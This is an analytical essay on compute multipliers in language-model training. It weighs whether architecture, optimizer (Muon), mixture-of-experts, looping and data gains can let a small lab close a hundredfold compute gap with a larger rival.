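Suppose a small lab has 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, a rival has 10²⁶, and both start with the old design. The small lab then finds a constant threefold gain. Effective compute is training compute times the multiplier of a lab's recipe, so the small lab's effective compute is now 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The resulting losses follow from the Chinchilla constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues.

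| | Effective compute (FLOP) | Power of ten | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lab, old design | 10²⁴ | 24.00 | 0.221 | 1.911 |
| Small lab, new design | 3 × 10²⁴ | 24.48 | 0.187 | 1.877 |
| Rival, old design | 10²⁶ | 26.00 | 0.109 | 1.799 |
| Rival, new design | 3 × 10²⁶ | 26.48 | 0.092 | 1.782 |

The new design removes 15.5% of the small lab's reducible loss, which is less than 2% of its total loss. The rival has 100 times as much compute, a gap of two powers of ten. The new design is equivalent to three times as much compute, or 0.48 of a power of ten, so it closes 24% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The small lab still trails the rival's old design by a factor of 33 in compute.

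The new design covers 31% of the gap in loss, slightly more than before, because the curve is steeper at the small lab's scale. If the rival copies the design, the ratio of effective compute returns to 100. The gap in loss is then 0.095, compared with 0.112 when both labs used the old design, because both are now closer to the floor.

With the refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the losses in the table become 1.960, 1.934, 1.880 and 1.869. The 24% stays the same, because once m is known, comparing it with the ratio of compute doesn't involve E, K or g.

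A design that raises the exponent would leave the small lab further behind once its rival copied it, because the design's multiplier grows with scale and the rival trains at a larger scale. If the exponent were 10 percent higher, the gap in effective compute would grow from a factor of 100, before either lab had the design, to a factor of 158 after both had it.

### The break-even condition

If the rival keeps its old recipe and has R times the compute, the small lab draws level when

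m(C) = R,

where C is the small lab's own training compute. The table gives the factor by which the small lab is still behind, R/m, and in brackets the share of the gap that the design covers on a logarithmic scale, log m / log R.

| Multiplier of the small lab's design | Rival has 10 times the compute | Rival has 100 times | Rival has 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7 (18%) | 67 (9%) | 667 (6%) |
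| 3 | 3.3 (48%) | 33 (24%) | 333 (16%) |
| 10 | level (100%) | 10 (50%) | 100 (33%) |
| 30 | ahead by a factor of 3 | 3.3 (74%) | 33 (49%) |

A lab that only just counts as small, with a tenth of its rival's compute, can catch up by using one very good design or a few decent ones. If the rival has 100 times as much compute, even design gains equivalent to a 30-fold increase in compute aren't enough.

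An increase in the scaling exponent can also meet the condition, but it has to be large. If a design only matches the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP and the small lab trains at 10²⁴ FLOP, the design would have to raise the exponent by half, from 0.154 to 0.230, to make up for a hundredfold gap in compute.

### What the multiplier depends on

The choice of baseline can change a multiplier severalfold. The 1.22 that Chu and colleagues report is relative to a mixture of experts. Relative to a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, the same model has a multiplier of 4.1. When Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers with LSTMs, an older design, efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year. Compared with dense transformers, the same series has a constant multiplier of two, so its efficiency advantage doesn't grow. When comparing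 competing labs, the right baseline is the recipe the rival uses now.

Both designs also need equally careful tuning. Chen and colleagues tuned each of their architectures separately, then tried one of the new ones with the standard transformer's settings. The new architecture's loss was 0.022 lower than the standard transformer's when it used its own settings, but only 0.014 lower when it used the transformer's, and the improvement in its exponent disappeared.

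Tuning the old design too little causes the opposite error. When Gundlach and colleagues trained an LSTM with the dropout settings that an earlier study recommended (dropout switches off random parts of a network during training), its loss was 6.5, compared with 5.9 without dropout. Keeping the recommended settings would have overstated the transformer's advantage. They acknowledge that more tuning could still narrow the gap. I expect this second error to be more common in papers that propose a new design, since their authors have more reason to tune the new model than the old one.

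The measured gain can also depend on how operations are counted. Chu and colleagues count the arithmetic of attention, and find that their model uses no more compute than its competitors. Under the common approximation, which leaves attention out, it uses 4–8% more, which would reduce a multiplier of 1.22 to roughly 1.15. Fewer operations don't always save time either, since a design that needs a third fewer operations but runs them at two-thirds of the speed occupies the chips for just as long. Some valuable changes don't show up in a FLOP count at all. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of Flash Attention, which runs the same attention calculation faster.

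When the exponents differ, the multiplier depends on the chosen loss. In the same study, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as efficient at 2.5. Even at a single scale, the conversion relies on constants that are hard to estimate precisely. If a new design lowers the loss by 0.02 at 10²⁴ FLOP, the gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.9 under the published Chinchilla constants and by 2.3 under the refitted ones.

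Multipliers based on benchmarks vary even more, because an improvement can help with one task but not another. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the fine-tuning behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, improved that ability as much as multiplying training compute by more than 3,900 would have. It brought no gain on many other language benchmarks.

### Amodei's account of multipliers

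The best-known use of the idea outside research papers is Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had just come close to the leading American models in some respects at a much lower reported training cost. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that this did not weaken the case for restricting chip exports to China.

According to Amodei, every frontier company regularly finds compute multipliers. Small ones of about 1.2x are frequent, medium ones of about 2x turn up sometimes, and very large ones of about 10x are rare. His essay gives no measurements for these figures. He also uses the term more broadly than the definition above, since he counts better use of hardware and compares new generations of chips to the same kind of gain. In his example, a multiplier of 2x cuts the cost of a result from $10 million to $5 million.

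If gains multiplied, a lab would need 26 gains of 1.2x, seven of 2x or two of 10x to cover a hundredfold gap in compute. In practice, gains can overlap. Gundlach and colleagues found that a set of changes whose individual multipliers had a product of 21.7 gave only a 7.9x gain when combined.

Amodei's main argument is that a more intelligent model is so valuable that companies put the whole saving into training a better one and go on to spend more. In the worked example, a rival that adopts the threefold design could reach its old loss of 1.80 with a third of the compute, but Amodei would expect it to use the full 10²⁶ FLOP and reach 1.78. He therefore predicts that American and Chinese labs will adopt any of DeepSeek's efficiency gains they lack and use them in training runs that cost billions of dollars.

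Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year, which fits this prediction. But Anthropic doesn't seem to spend all the money on larger training runs for each model, since McCandlish said that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

Amodei also disputes that DeepSeek was unusually efficient. He guesses that the cost of a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year. DeepSeek-V3 finished training well after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that trend alone would make it three to four times cheaper. It was also weaker, which Amodei estimates as a factor of about two in compute, so a cost about eight times lower would have been on trend. If these estimates are right, DeepSeek had a large multiplier over American labs' recipes from a year earlier, and perhaps none over their current ones. Outsiders can't check this closely, because Amodei gives Sonnet's cost only as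 a few tens of millions of dollars. He concedes that a single scaling curve is a crude average, since models have different strengths.

In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei still held that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic factors. Raw compute is first on his list, which also includes the quality and breadth of the data, a training objective that keeps working at scale, and numerical stability. The factors other than compute are all part of the recipe, so a small lab can still gain something from better design even if this strong version of the view is right.

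## What past changes to the training recipe have been worth

Amodei gave no measurements for his multipliers of 1.2x, 2x and 10x, but several research groups have measured what particular changes are worth. Most single changes are worth less than 2x. The larger gains came from the transformer, mixtures of experts and better data, and estimates of these gains vary a lot with the scale of the experiment.

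### Small changes, one at a time

In a study published in November 2025 and later revised, Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and changed one component at a time. They tried several learning rates for each version and trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

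| Older choice | Newer choice | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Normalization after each block | Normalization before each block | 1.87 |
| LayerNorm | RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | 1.09 |
| SGD optimizer | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Older learning rate schedules | Cosine decay | under 1.05 |

The activation function is the simple nonlinear function inside each layer, and the position encoding gives the network the order of the tokens. Normalization rescales the numbers passing through the network so that they don't become too large or too small. AdamW, the standard optimizer of recent years, sets the step size for each parameter separately, while SGD uses one step size for all of them.

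These gains don't simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro" transformer, which combines the older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole path from an LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x, as mentioned earlier. Dividing these by the Retro figures gives a predicted and a measured gain of about 6x each for the step from the LSTM to the Retro transformer, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the small changes made after that step.

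They suggest that an old component may do more damage in a modern network than it did in its original one, much as a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. If so, testing components one by one overstates what each contributed. The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33x comes from curves fitted to many runs, while comparing individual runs gives 2.7x. Both are below 3.55x, so a lab that tests its ideas separately and multiplies the results will probably overestimate its own recipe.

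### Gains that disappear in other hands

Many published improvements fail when somebody else tests them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt dozens of proposed modifications in one Google codebase. They compared them with a standard 223-million-parameter transformer, using the same text and hyperparameters and roughly the same number of either parameters or operations.

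Most of the modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Some minor changes helped, such as SwiGLU, which lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.789. Most of the others that helped added parameters, made training slower, or were developed in the same codebase. The Switch Transformer, an early mixture of experts, had the lowest loss (1.758), and it added parameters and was developed in that codebase.

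Narang and colleagues checked whether their mistakes could explain the failures. They asked the creators of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two improved on the first attempt, and the best still had a loss of 2.265, compared with 2.182 for the standard transformer at the same stage of training.

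Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, tested 19 newer modifications on models with 1.2 billion parameters. They scored the models on 12 benchmarks and trained the baseline three times to see how much scores vary by chance. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only two modifications clearly beat the baseline. The better one raised the average score by 0.9 percentage points. The other failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

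Apart from the Universal Transformer test, neither team tuned the modifications separately, so some that failed may have worked with better settings. The studies are better evidence of what a lab gains by adding a published idea to its existing recipe than of what the idea could do after careful tuning. Zhao and colleagues also found that comparing designs by loss alone can mislead. One attention variant had a loss only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its average benchmark score was 16 points lower.

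### The Muon optimizer

Muon, a recent optimizer, has done better than most proposals, and Moonshot used a variant of it to train Kimi K2. AdamW calculates each parameter's adjustment from that parameter's own history, whereas Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. The matrix of calculated adjustments, G, can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths of the separate directions in which the layer could change. Muon replaces G with an approximation of UVᵀ, which gives all the directions the same strength, so a few strong ones no longer dominate the step.

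A fair central estimate is that Muon is worth 1.4x as much compute, but researchers disagree about whether the gain lasts as models grow. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared Muon and nine other optimizers with a carefully tuned AdamW. The best optimizers' gain over AdamW fell from 1.4x at 100 million parameters to 1.1x at 1.2 billion. The researchers attribute many published claims of 2x to weak baselines. In one widely copied setup, tuning AdamW's learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast.

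Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Muon gave a steady gain of about 1.4x in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters (*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*). To get this gain, they had to use the right formula to adjust the learning rate and weight decay as the network became wider. With the wrong formula, the gain quickly vanished, which might explain why other teams saw it shrink. Since a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, slightly poor tuning can hide Muon's entire advantage.

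Experiments from 2026 haven't settled the disagreement. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports a multiplier of 1.55 for Muon and nearly the same exponent as for AdamW, which would make the gain constant. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports gains that diminish at larger scales. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports the largest of these tests, comparing the optimizers on mixtures of experts trained with about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Muon matched or beat AdamW on benchmarks, and its advantage grew when each training step covered more text.

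Muon's saving in compute doesn't always save time. In the small language-model tests of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), AdamW was faster in elapsed time because Muon's own calculations took more than half of the training time. The overhead was probably that high because the tests used a basic implementation, since Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that got it below 10%.

### Gains that grow with compute

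Some designs have an advantage at one scale and lose it at another. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and found that the best architecture changed with the amount of compute. The standard transformer wasn't always the best at a given size, but it improved the most as compute grew. Going from the "base" to the "large" size lowered its loss by 8.4%, compared with 2.7% for the Performer, which uses an approximation of attention that takes less compute. Tay and colleagues used one training setup for every architecture, so some of these differences may come from tuning.

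Gundlach and colleagues found a larger effect when they compared transformers with LSTMs. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted a power law to each.

| Design | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 |
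| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

The transformer's multiplier rose from 7.9x to 29x as the reducible loss fell to 2.5 because the LSTM and the modern transformer have different exponents. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues put the multiplier at about 77x at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared.

They treat the gain from the Retro to the modern transformer as constant because the two exponents are so close. But if the small difference between them is real, the extrapolated gain would roughly double between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP.

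Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, gives the following estimates.

| Change | Compute multiplier | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by the 2020 advice | 352 | 72% |
| Resizing by the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and small changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

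The 3.7x estimate is based on the assumption that developers followed the 2020 advice until 2022. Estimates from historical records of models put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 higher, at about 22,000x.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude from this that large developers gain more than small ones from the same ideas. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be only about 20x instead of 3,360x. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison with figures from an earlier version of the study. In those figures, better algorithms brought a gain of 21,400x along the path of growing compute up to 2025, but only 155x for a developer that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

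They also conclude that the measured rate of progress depends on the reference model, as the earlier comparison with LSTMs and dense transformers showed. Developers of notable models used about four times as much compute each year, which increased the transformer's advantage over the LSTM without any new idea.

The second conclusion makes the first less important for competition between labs. Suppose a large lab has 100 times as much compute as a small one, and both switch from LSTMs to transformers. The gap between them grows from a factor of 100 to about 600 if measured in LSTM compute, but stays at 100 if measured in transformer compute. The effect on loss is the same whichever measure is used. According to the fitted exponents, the large lab's reducible loss was 27% below the small lab's before the switch and is 35% below it afterward. So the large lab pulls further ahead, but by much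 less than the increase from 100 to 600 suggests.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models that also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs. But their own largest runs took only around 10¹⁷ FLOP, estimated with C = 6ND, so the 352x relies on extending the curves by a factor of about 100,000. Even the 29x probably involves some extrapolation, because on the fitted curve an LSTM would need several times more compute than the largest LSTM run to reach a reducible loss of 2.5.

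Small errors in the exponents have large effects when extrapolated that far. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25%, holding fixed the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Throughout that range, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction still made up most of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

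Better tuning of the LSTM could change its exponent as well as narrow the gap. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and published very little about scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues did test one alternative, a two-layer LSTM, but it did worse than the single-layer version. The comparison could also understate the transformer's advantage, because all the models trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, which leaves little room for a transformer to benefit from looking far back in a text.

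### Mixtures of experts

Gundlach and colleagues assumed, based on earlier studies, that mixtures of experts give a constant 2x gain over dense transformers. They didn't train any themselves. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) present strong evidence that the gain is larger and grows with compute. The team, at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, after finding suitable hyperparameters separately for dense models and mixtures of experts. The gain rose as a power of compute and was higher when a smaller share of the experts was active for each token.

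Their fitted formula predicted a gain of more than 7x at 10²² FLOP for a model that activates 3.1% of its experts, about the same share as in Beam. To check this, they trained a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, each on a trillion tokens. The mixture of experts had a slightly lower loss and slightly better benchmark results with about a seventh of the compute. The comparison isn't quite the compute multiplier defined earlier, because neither model had the compute-optimal ratio of data to size. The mixture of experts also needs nearly three times as much memory to hold its parameters.

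Other estimates differ widely. The results of Chu and colleagues imply that an ordinary mixture of experts is worth about 3.4x over a dense transformer. Forethought cites another study that estimates 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. Forethought also argues that Gundlach and colleagues underestimated how much of past progress depended on scale. Replacing their 2x with 7x would raise the 3,360x to about 12,000x.

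Tay and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because the Switch Transformer improved much more slowly with compute than the standard transformer in their tests. But they warn that they scaled the largest Switch model badly. The second-largest reached a loss of 1.56, using a third fewer operations per pass than a standard transformer that reached 1.61. The case that the gain grows with compute is therefore fairly good, as it is for several designs from 2026, but the rate of growth is uncertain.

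### Better data

All the comparisons so far hold the training text fixed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, varied both the text and the model. They chose a published model recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differ in optimizer, position encoding, normalization and other parts. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger, and its makers used a trained classifier to pick pages likely to improve a model.

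Because the models were trained on different text, Patel and Han compared them by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the model changes were worth a 3.7x increase in compute and the data changes 12.0x. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding a fixed effect for the model to one for the dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, gains that add in score multiply in compute, so the combined gain is about 44x.

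The whole field published these improvements over six years. If one small lab had found all of them on its own while its rival kept the 2019 model and data, the small lab would still not have made up for a hundredfold gap in compute. The model changes alone would not have made up for a fourfold gap. They could be worth more at larger scale, especially since the advantage of mixtures of experts seems to grow with compute.

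The 12x gain from data would probably shrink at larger scale. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit most from careful selection because they have little capacity to waste, while large ones can learn from almost any text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run has to repeat it many times. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. The measured gain also depends on the test, since a dataset full of explanatory pages may help more with multiple-choice questions than with predicting general text.

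*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, reaches a similar split with a much rougher method. It uses the example of nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73 of training, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The essay attributes this 600-fold fall in cost to cheaper hardware (6x), better learning algorithms (5x), software optimization (2.5x) and better data (8x). These are guesses by a writer who admits to having no experience training language models. Another guess in the essay is that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 total less than 10x.

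Patel and Han argue that model research still mattered, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. As networks, training runs and clusters grow, the gradients used to update the model can explode or vanish, memory can run out and training can become too slow to finish. Much of the work on normalization, initialization, attention and mixtures of experts dealt with such problems. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP captures little of the benefit of solving them, because they hardly arise at that scale. But a lab with 100 times as much compute as its rivals can benefit from the extra compute only if its design still trains reliably at the larger scale.

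## New designs whose advantage grows with scale

Apart from the switch to the transformer, no single change measured so far would make up for a hundredfold gap in compute. A small lab could still close such a gap by finding another design with a higher scaling exponent, because the design's multiplier would grow as the lab trained larger models. In September 2026, researchers at a university and a small lab reported such designs.

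### Why few people expected a higher exponent

According to Chen and colleagues, the conventional wisdom is that a new architecture shifts the curve of loss against compute but doesn't make it steeper. Hestness and colleagues found some early evidence for this in their experiments, and theorists have offered two explanations.

The more common explanation is that the exponents come from the data. Some patterns in language are very common and many more are rare, and their frequencies roughly follow a power law. If a model learns the common patterns first, its loss also falls as a power law, and the exponent depends on those frequencies, not on the network.

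Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that the exponents come from features that nearly all current language models share. They split the reducible loss into three parts:

- The part due to limited training falls as D^(-1/3), because of the softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities.
- The part due to limited width falls as 1/width, because the network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions.
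- The part due to limited depth falls as 1/depth, because the layers mostly average out one another's errors.

The number of parameters N grows as width² × depth, so in a well-proportioned network the last two parts together fall as N^(-1/3). Putting a = b = 1/3 into g = ab/(a+b) gives a compute exponent of 1/6, or 0.167, which is between the published Chinchilla value of 0.154 and the refitted 0.178.

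Both explanations imply that most new architectures would change only the constants. But Liu and Gore present theirs as a hypothesis and don't rule out that a sufficiently different design could have better exponents.

Researchers may also have overlooked higher exponents because finding them takes a lot of tuning. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier studies of similar designs didn't tune the settings and the split between model size and data separately for each architecture.

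### Growing a model during training

Chen and colleagues, of New York University and the small lab Q Labs, started from the idea that transformers waste some of their depth. They divided the layers of their networks into three roughly equal parts. The prelude turns the text into an internal representation, the core processes it, and the coda produces the prediction. They then tested three changes.

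The first is looping, which runs the core more than once for each token. A looped model uses the same weights on every pass, so it becomes deeper without gaining parameters. The tests also included an untied version, in which each pass has its own weights.

The second is model growth. Training starts with two passes through the core and later switches to four. In the untied version, the software copies the trained core at the switch and then trains the copies separately. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so the extra layers may do little early in training even though they would use compute at every step.

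The third is a boundary operator, a small calculation between passes and before the coda:

h → Norm(h) + αe

Here h is the network's current internal state, e is the output of the prelude, and α is a tuned constant. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. As the total grows, later layers change it by a smaller fraction, and the deepest ones may barely affect the prediction. The operator scales the total back to a standard size and adds the prelude's output again.

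For each architecture, the team tuned the settings on a small model, found the best number of tokens per parameter, and fitted a rule for lowering the learning rate in larger models. For the growing models, they also worked out when to add the extra passes. They then trained seven or eight sizes of each architecture, using up to about 10²⁰ FLOP. The multipliers are relative to a standard dense transformer.

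| Design | Multiplier at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Multiplier at 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper standard transformer | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator alone | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator, two untied passes | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Boundary operator, looped growth | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Boundary operator, untied growth | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The boundary operator and growth both give gains that increase with compute, while extra depth alone gives a constant gain. Chen and colleagues think the gains increase because larger compute-optimal models are deeper, and deeper models waste a larger share of their depth. One of their tests supports this explanation, since the boundary operator's gain stopped growing when they enlarged the models only in width.

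To check the trend at larger scale, they repeated the comparison on a second web dataset and trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with untied growth, using 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Its loss was 0.03 below the forecast. The fitted curves give a multiplier of 1.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 at the scale of this run, and it would reach 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

The large run confirms only the new design's curve, because the team didn't train a standard transformer at that scale. The 1.8x figure comes from comparing the new design with an extrapolation of the old one, and the 2.7x figure comes from extending both curves by a further factor of about 8,000. The fitted exponents are close, at 0.1146 for untied growth and 0.1095 for the standard transformer. The difference is larger than the statistical error, but a gain that will eventually level off can look like a higher exponent over a range of only two powers of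 ten.

The 7.4-billion-parameter model also matched the estimated score of a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on a set of 22 benchmarks, with about a twentieth of the compute. The two models trained on different data, and the fitted gain from the new design would explain only a small part of the difference in compute.

Looping gave a larger gain when text was scarce. Chen and colleagues trained models for ten epochs on 100 million tokens, which made the larger ones overfit. Even with weight decay tuned for each size, models that ran the core once needed 2.2 times as much compute to match the loss of a looped model. The best number of passes rose from about one to about seven as compute increased, probably because extra passes add depth without adding parameters that can memorize the text. With four epochs, the best number stayed between one and two. The gain therefore seems to matter mainly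 to labs that repeat their text many more times than Reflection AI did for Beam.

### What the gain would be worth to a small lab

A multiplier of 2.7 isn't enough to close even a tenfold gap. With the two fitted exponents, it grows by only about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, so it wouldn't reach 10 until around 10³⁷ FLOP.

Suppose a small lab trains with 10²⁴ FLOP and a rival with 10²⁶. If the fitted curves hold, untied growth would multiply the small lab's effective compute by about 2.4, reducing the rival's lead from a factor of 100 to about 41. But Chen and colleagues have published the design, so the rival can adopt it too. That would multiply the rival's effective compute by about 3.0 and widen its lead to a factor of about 124.

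The rival may also start from a better design than the baseline in these experiments. Chen and colleagues tested only dense transformers, while many leading models are mixtures of experts. Nobody knows yet how much of the gain from growth would remain if a lab combined growth with a mixture of experts.

However, the discovery took little compute. Most of the runs used one machine with eight H100 chips. The largest used two of these machines and took about 2,700 times less compute than Beam's pretraining. A lab doesn't need a frontier budget to find a design whose advantage grows over the range it can test, so a small lab could plausibly find a better one.

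### Mixtures of experts and looping at larger scale

Researchers first predicted that the advantage of mixtures of experts would shrink with scale. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) found in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* that routing tokens to experts helped less as models grew, although they expected some benefit to remain beyond 900 billion parameters.

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion and explained why. Clark and colleagues had trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. This was too little text for the largest models, and a shortage of text hurts mixtures of experts more than dense models. They had also made each expert as large as the ordinary block it replaced. Krajewski and colleagues varied the amount of text and divided the experts into smaller ones,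 so that each token could use a more precise combination of them.

Their fitted law predicts that a mixture of experts trained with 10²⁰ FLOP will match a dense transformer trained with 20 times as much compute, and that this multiple will exceed 40 beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. Part of the increase comes from using smaller experts at larger budgets. By the 6ND rule, each of their runs used less than 10²⁰ FLOP, so the prediction for 10²⁵ FLOP extrapolates the law by a factor of more than 100,000 in compute.

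The later experiments of Tian and colleagues also found a growing gain, though a smaller one. This growth may have limits. A theoretical study, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants. Mixtures of experts also no longer give a small lab much advantage, because its rivals use them too.

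Looping also did poorly at first. *SMELT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of dense transformers in which r passes through the same layers were worth only about r^0.46 separate layers. Two passes therefore used as much compute as two separate layers but were worth only about 1.4. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that experts can make up for this weakness, because the router can send a token to different experts on each pass.

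Wang and colleagues, at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other institutions, tested looping against a modern mixture of experts. They ran the middle half of the layers twice and made the network narrower to offset the extra compute. They then added experts until the total number of parameters nearly matched the original. The two designs also needed similar amounts of memory to process long texts, so the comparison is unusually fair.

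Wang and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.250 for the looped design and 0.237 for the ordinary one, using models of up to 54 billion parameters. Looping saved 7–10% of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and 15–18% at 10²¹. At 10²² the curves predict a saving of 20–24%, but for the sparser models the 95% intervals run from zero to about 50%. They say predictions for 10²⁵ FLOP would require training runs at that scale.

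The benefit of adding passes levels off. The Meta study *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) fitted a law in which each pass adds less than the one before and the total gain for a given model approaches a ceiling. When fitted to runs of dense models with up to eight passes, the law predicted the loss with 16 passes with a typical error of 0.009, compared with 0.031 for the better of two laws without a ceiling. Adding experts raised the ceiling. In the study's largest test, a looped model matched an ordinary one about twice its size on reasoning benchmarks with the same training compute, so looping saved memory but not training compute.

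NESTOR, Chu and colleagues' design that routes tokens among separate attention blocks, seems to have a gain that stays constant as scale grows. Its exponent is nearly the same as that of an ordinary mixture of experts, and its multipliers over that baseline were 1.17, 1.13, 1.29 and 1.22 at four increasing sizes. The team's simplified theoretical model also gives a constant compute ratio for texts of a given length.

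NESTOR's advantage does grow with the length of the text. Chu and colleagues trained their largest models further on longer texts, with equal compute and new documents. The difference in loss rose from 0.021 at about 4,000 tokens to 0.058 at about 64,000.

| Design | Baseline | Multiplier at lower compute | Multiplier at higher compute | Growth per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
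| Untied growth | Dense transformer | 1.30 at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.55 at 10²⁰ | 1.09 |
| Fine-grained experts | Dense transformer | 20 at 10²⁰ (fitted) | Over 40 beyond 10²⁵ (extrapolated) | About 1.15 |
| Looped mixture of experts | Mixture of experts | 1.07–1.11 at 10²⁰ | 1.17–1.22 at 10²¹ | About 1.1 |
| NESTOR | Mixture of experts | 1.17 at 2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.22 at 3 × 10²⁰ | No clear trend |

In these studies, even the growing multipliers rise by only about 10–15% for each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the transformer's multiplier over the LSTM rose by a factor of about 2.4. If a new design only matched the transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP but improved on it that quickly, its multiplier would be about 33 at 10²⁴ FLOP. A small lab with such a design could overtake a rival with ten times its compute and come close to one with a hundred times. None of the 2026 results are close to that rate of growth,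 but the transformer shows that it is possible.

### Why some advantages disappear

A design can lose its advantage as models grow because its proportions don't suit larger ones. Chen and colleagues tested a looped model with two layers in the prelude and three in the coda at every size, so only the core grew. Those five layers make up most of a small network but only a small part of a large one, and at the largest budgets the model did worse than a standard transformer.

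In the same study, the Muon optimizer kept a constant advantage when models became only wider, but its advantage shrank when they became both wider and deeper. This may partly explain why researchers disagree about whether Muon's advantage lasts.

Some designs save compute by restricting what the network can do, and the restriction may limit performance more as models improve. With sliding-window attention, each token can draw only on the most recent stretch of text. Chu and colleagues found that adding it to a mixture of experts made training more efficient, in some cases about as efficient as NESTOR. But as the models grew, the sliding-window models fell behind NESTOR, and their fitted curves level off at a higher loss. Chu and colleagues suggest the fixed window could be the cause, since NESTOR's routing can bring together tokens from anywhere in the text.

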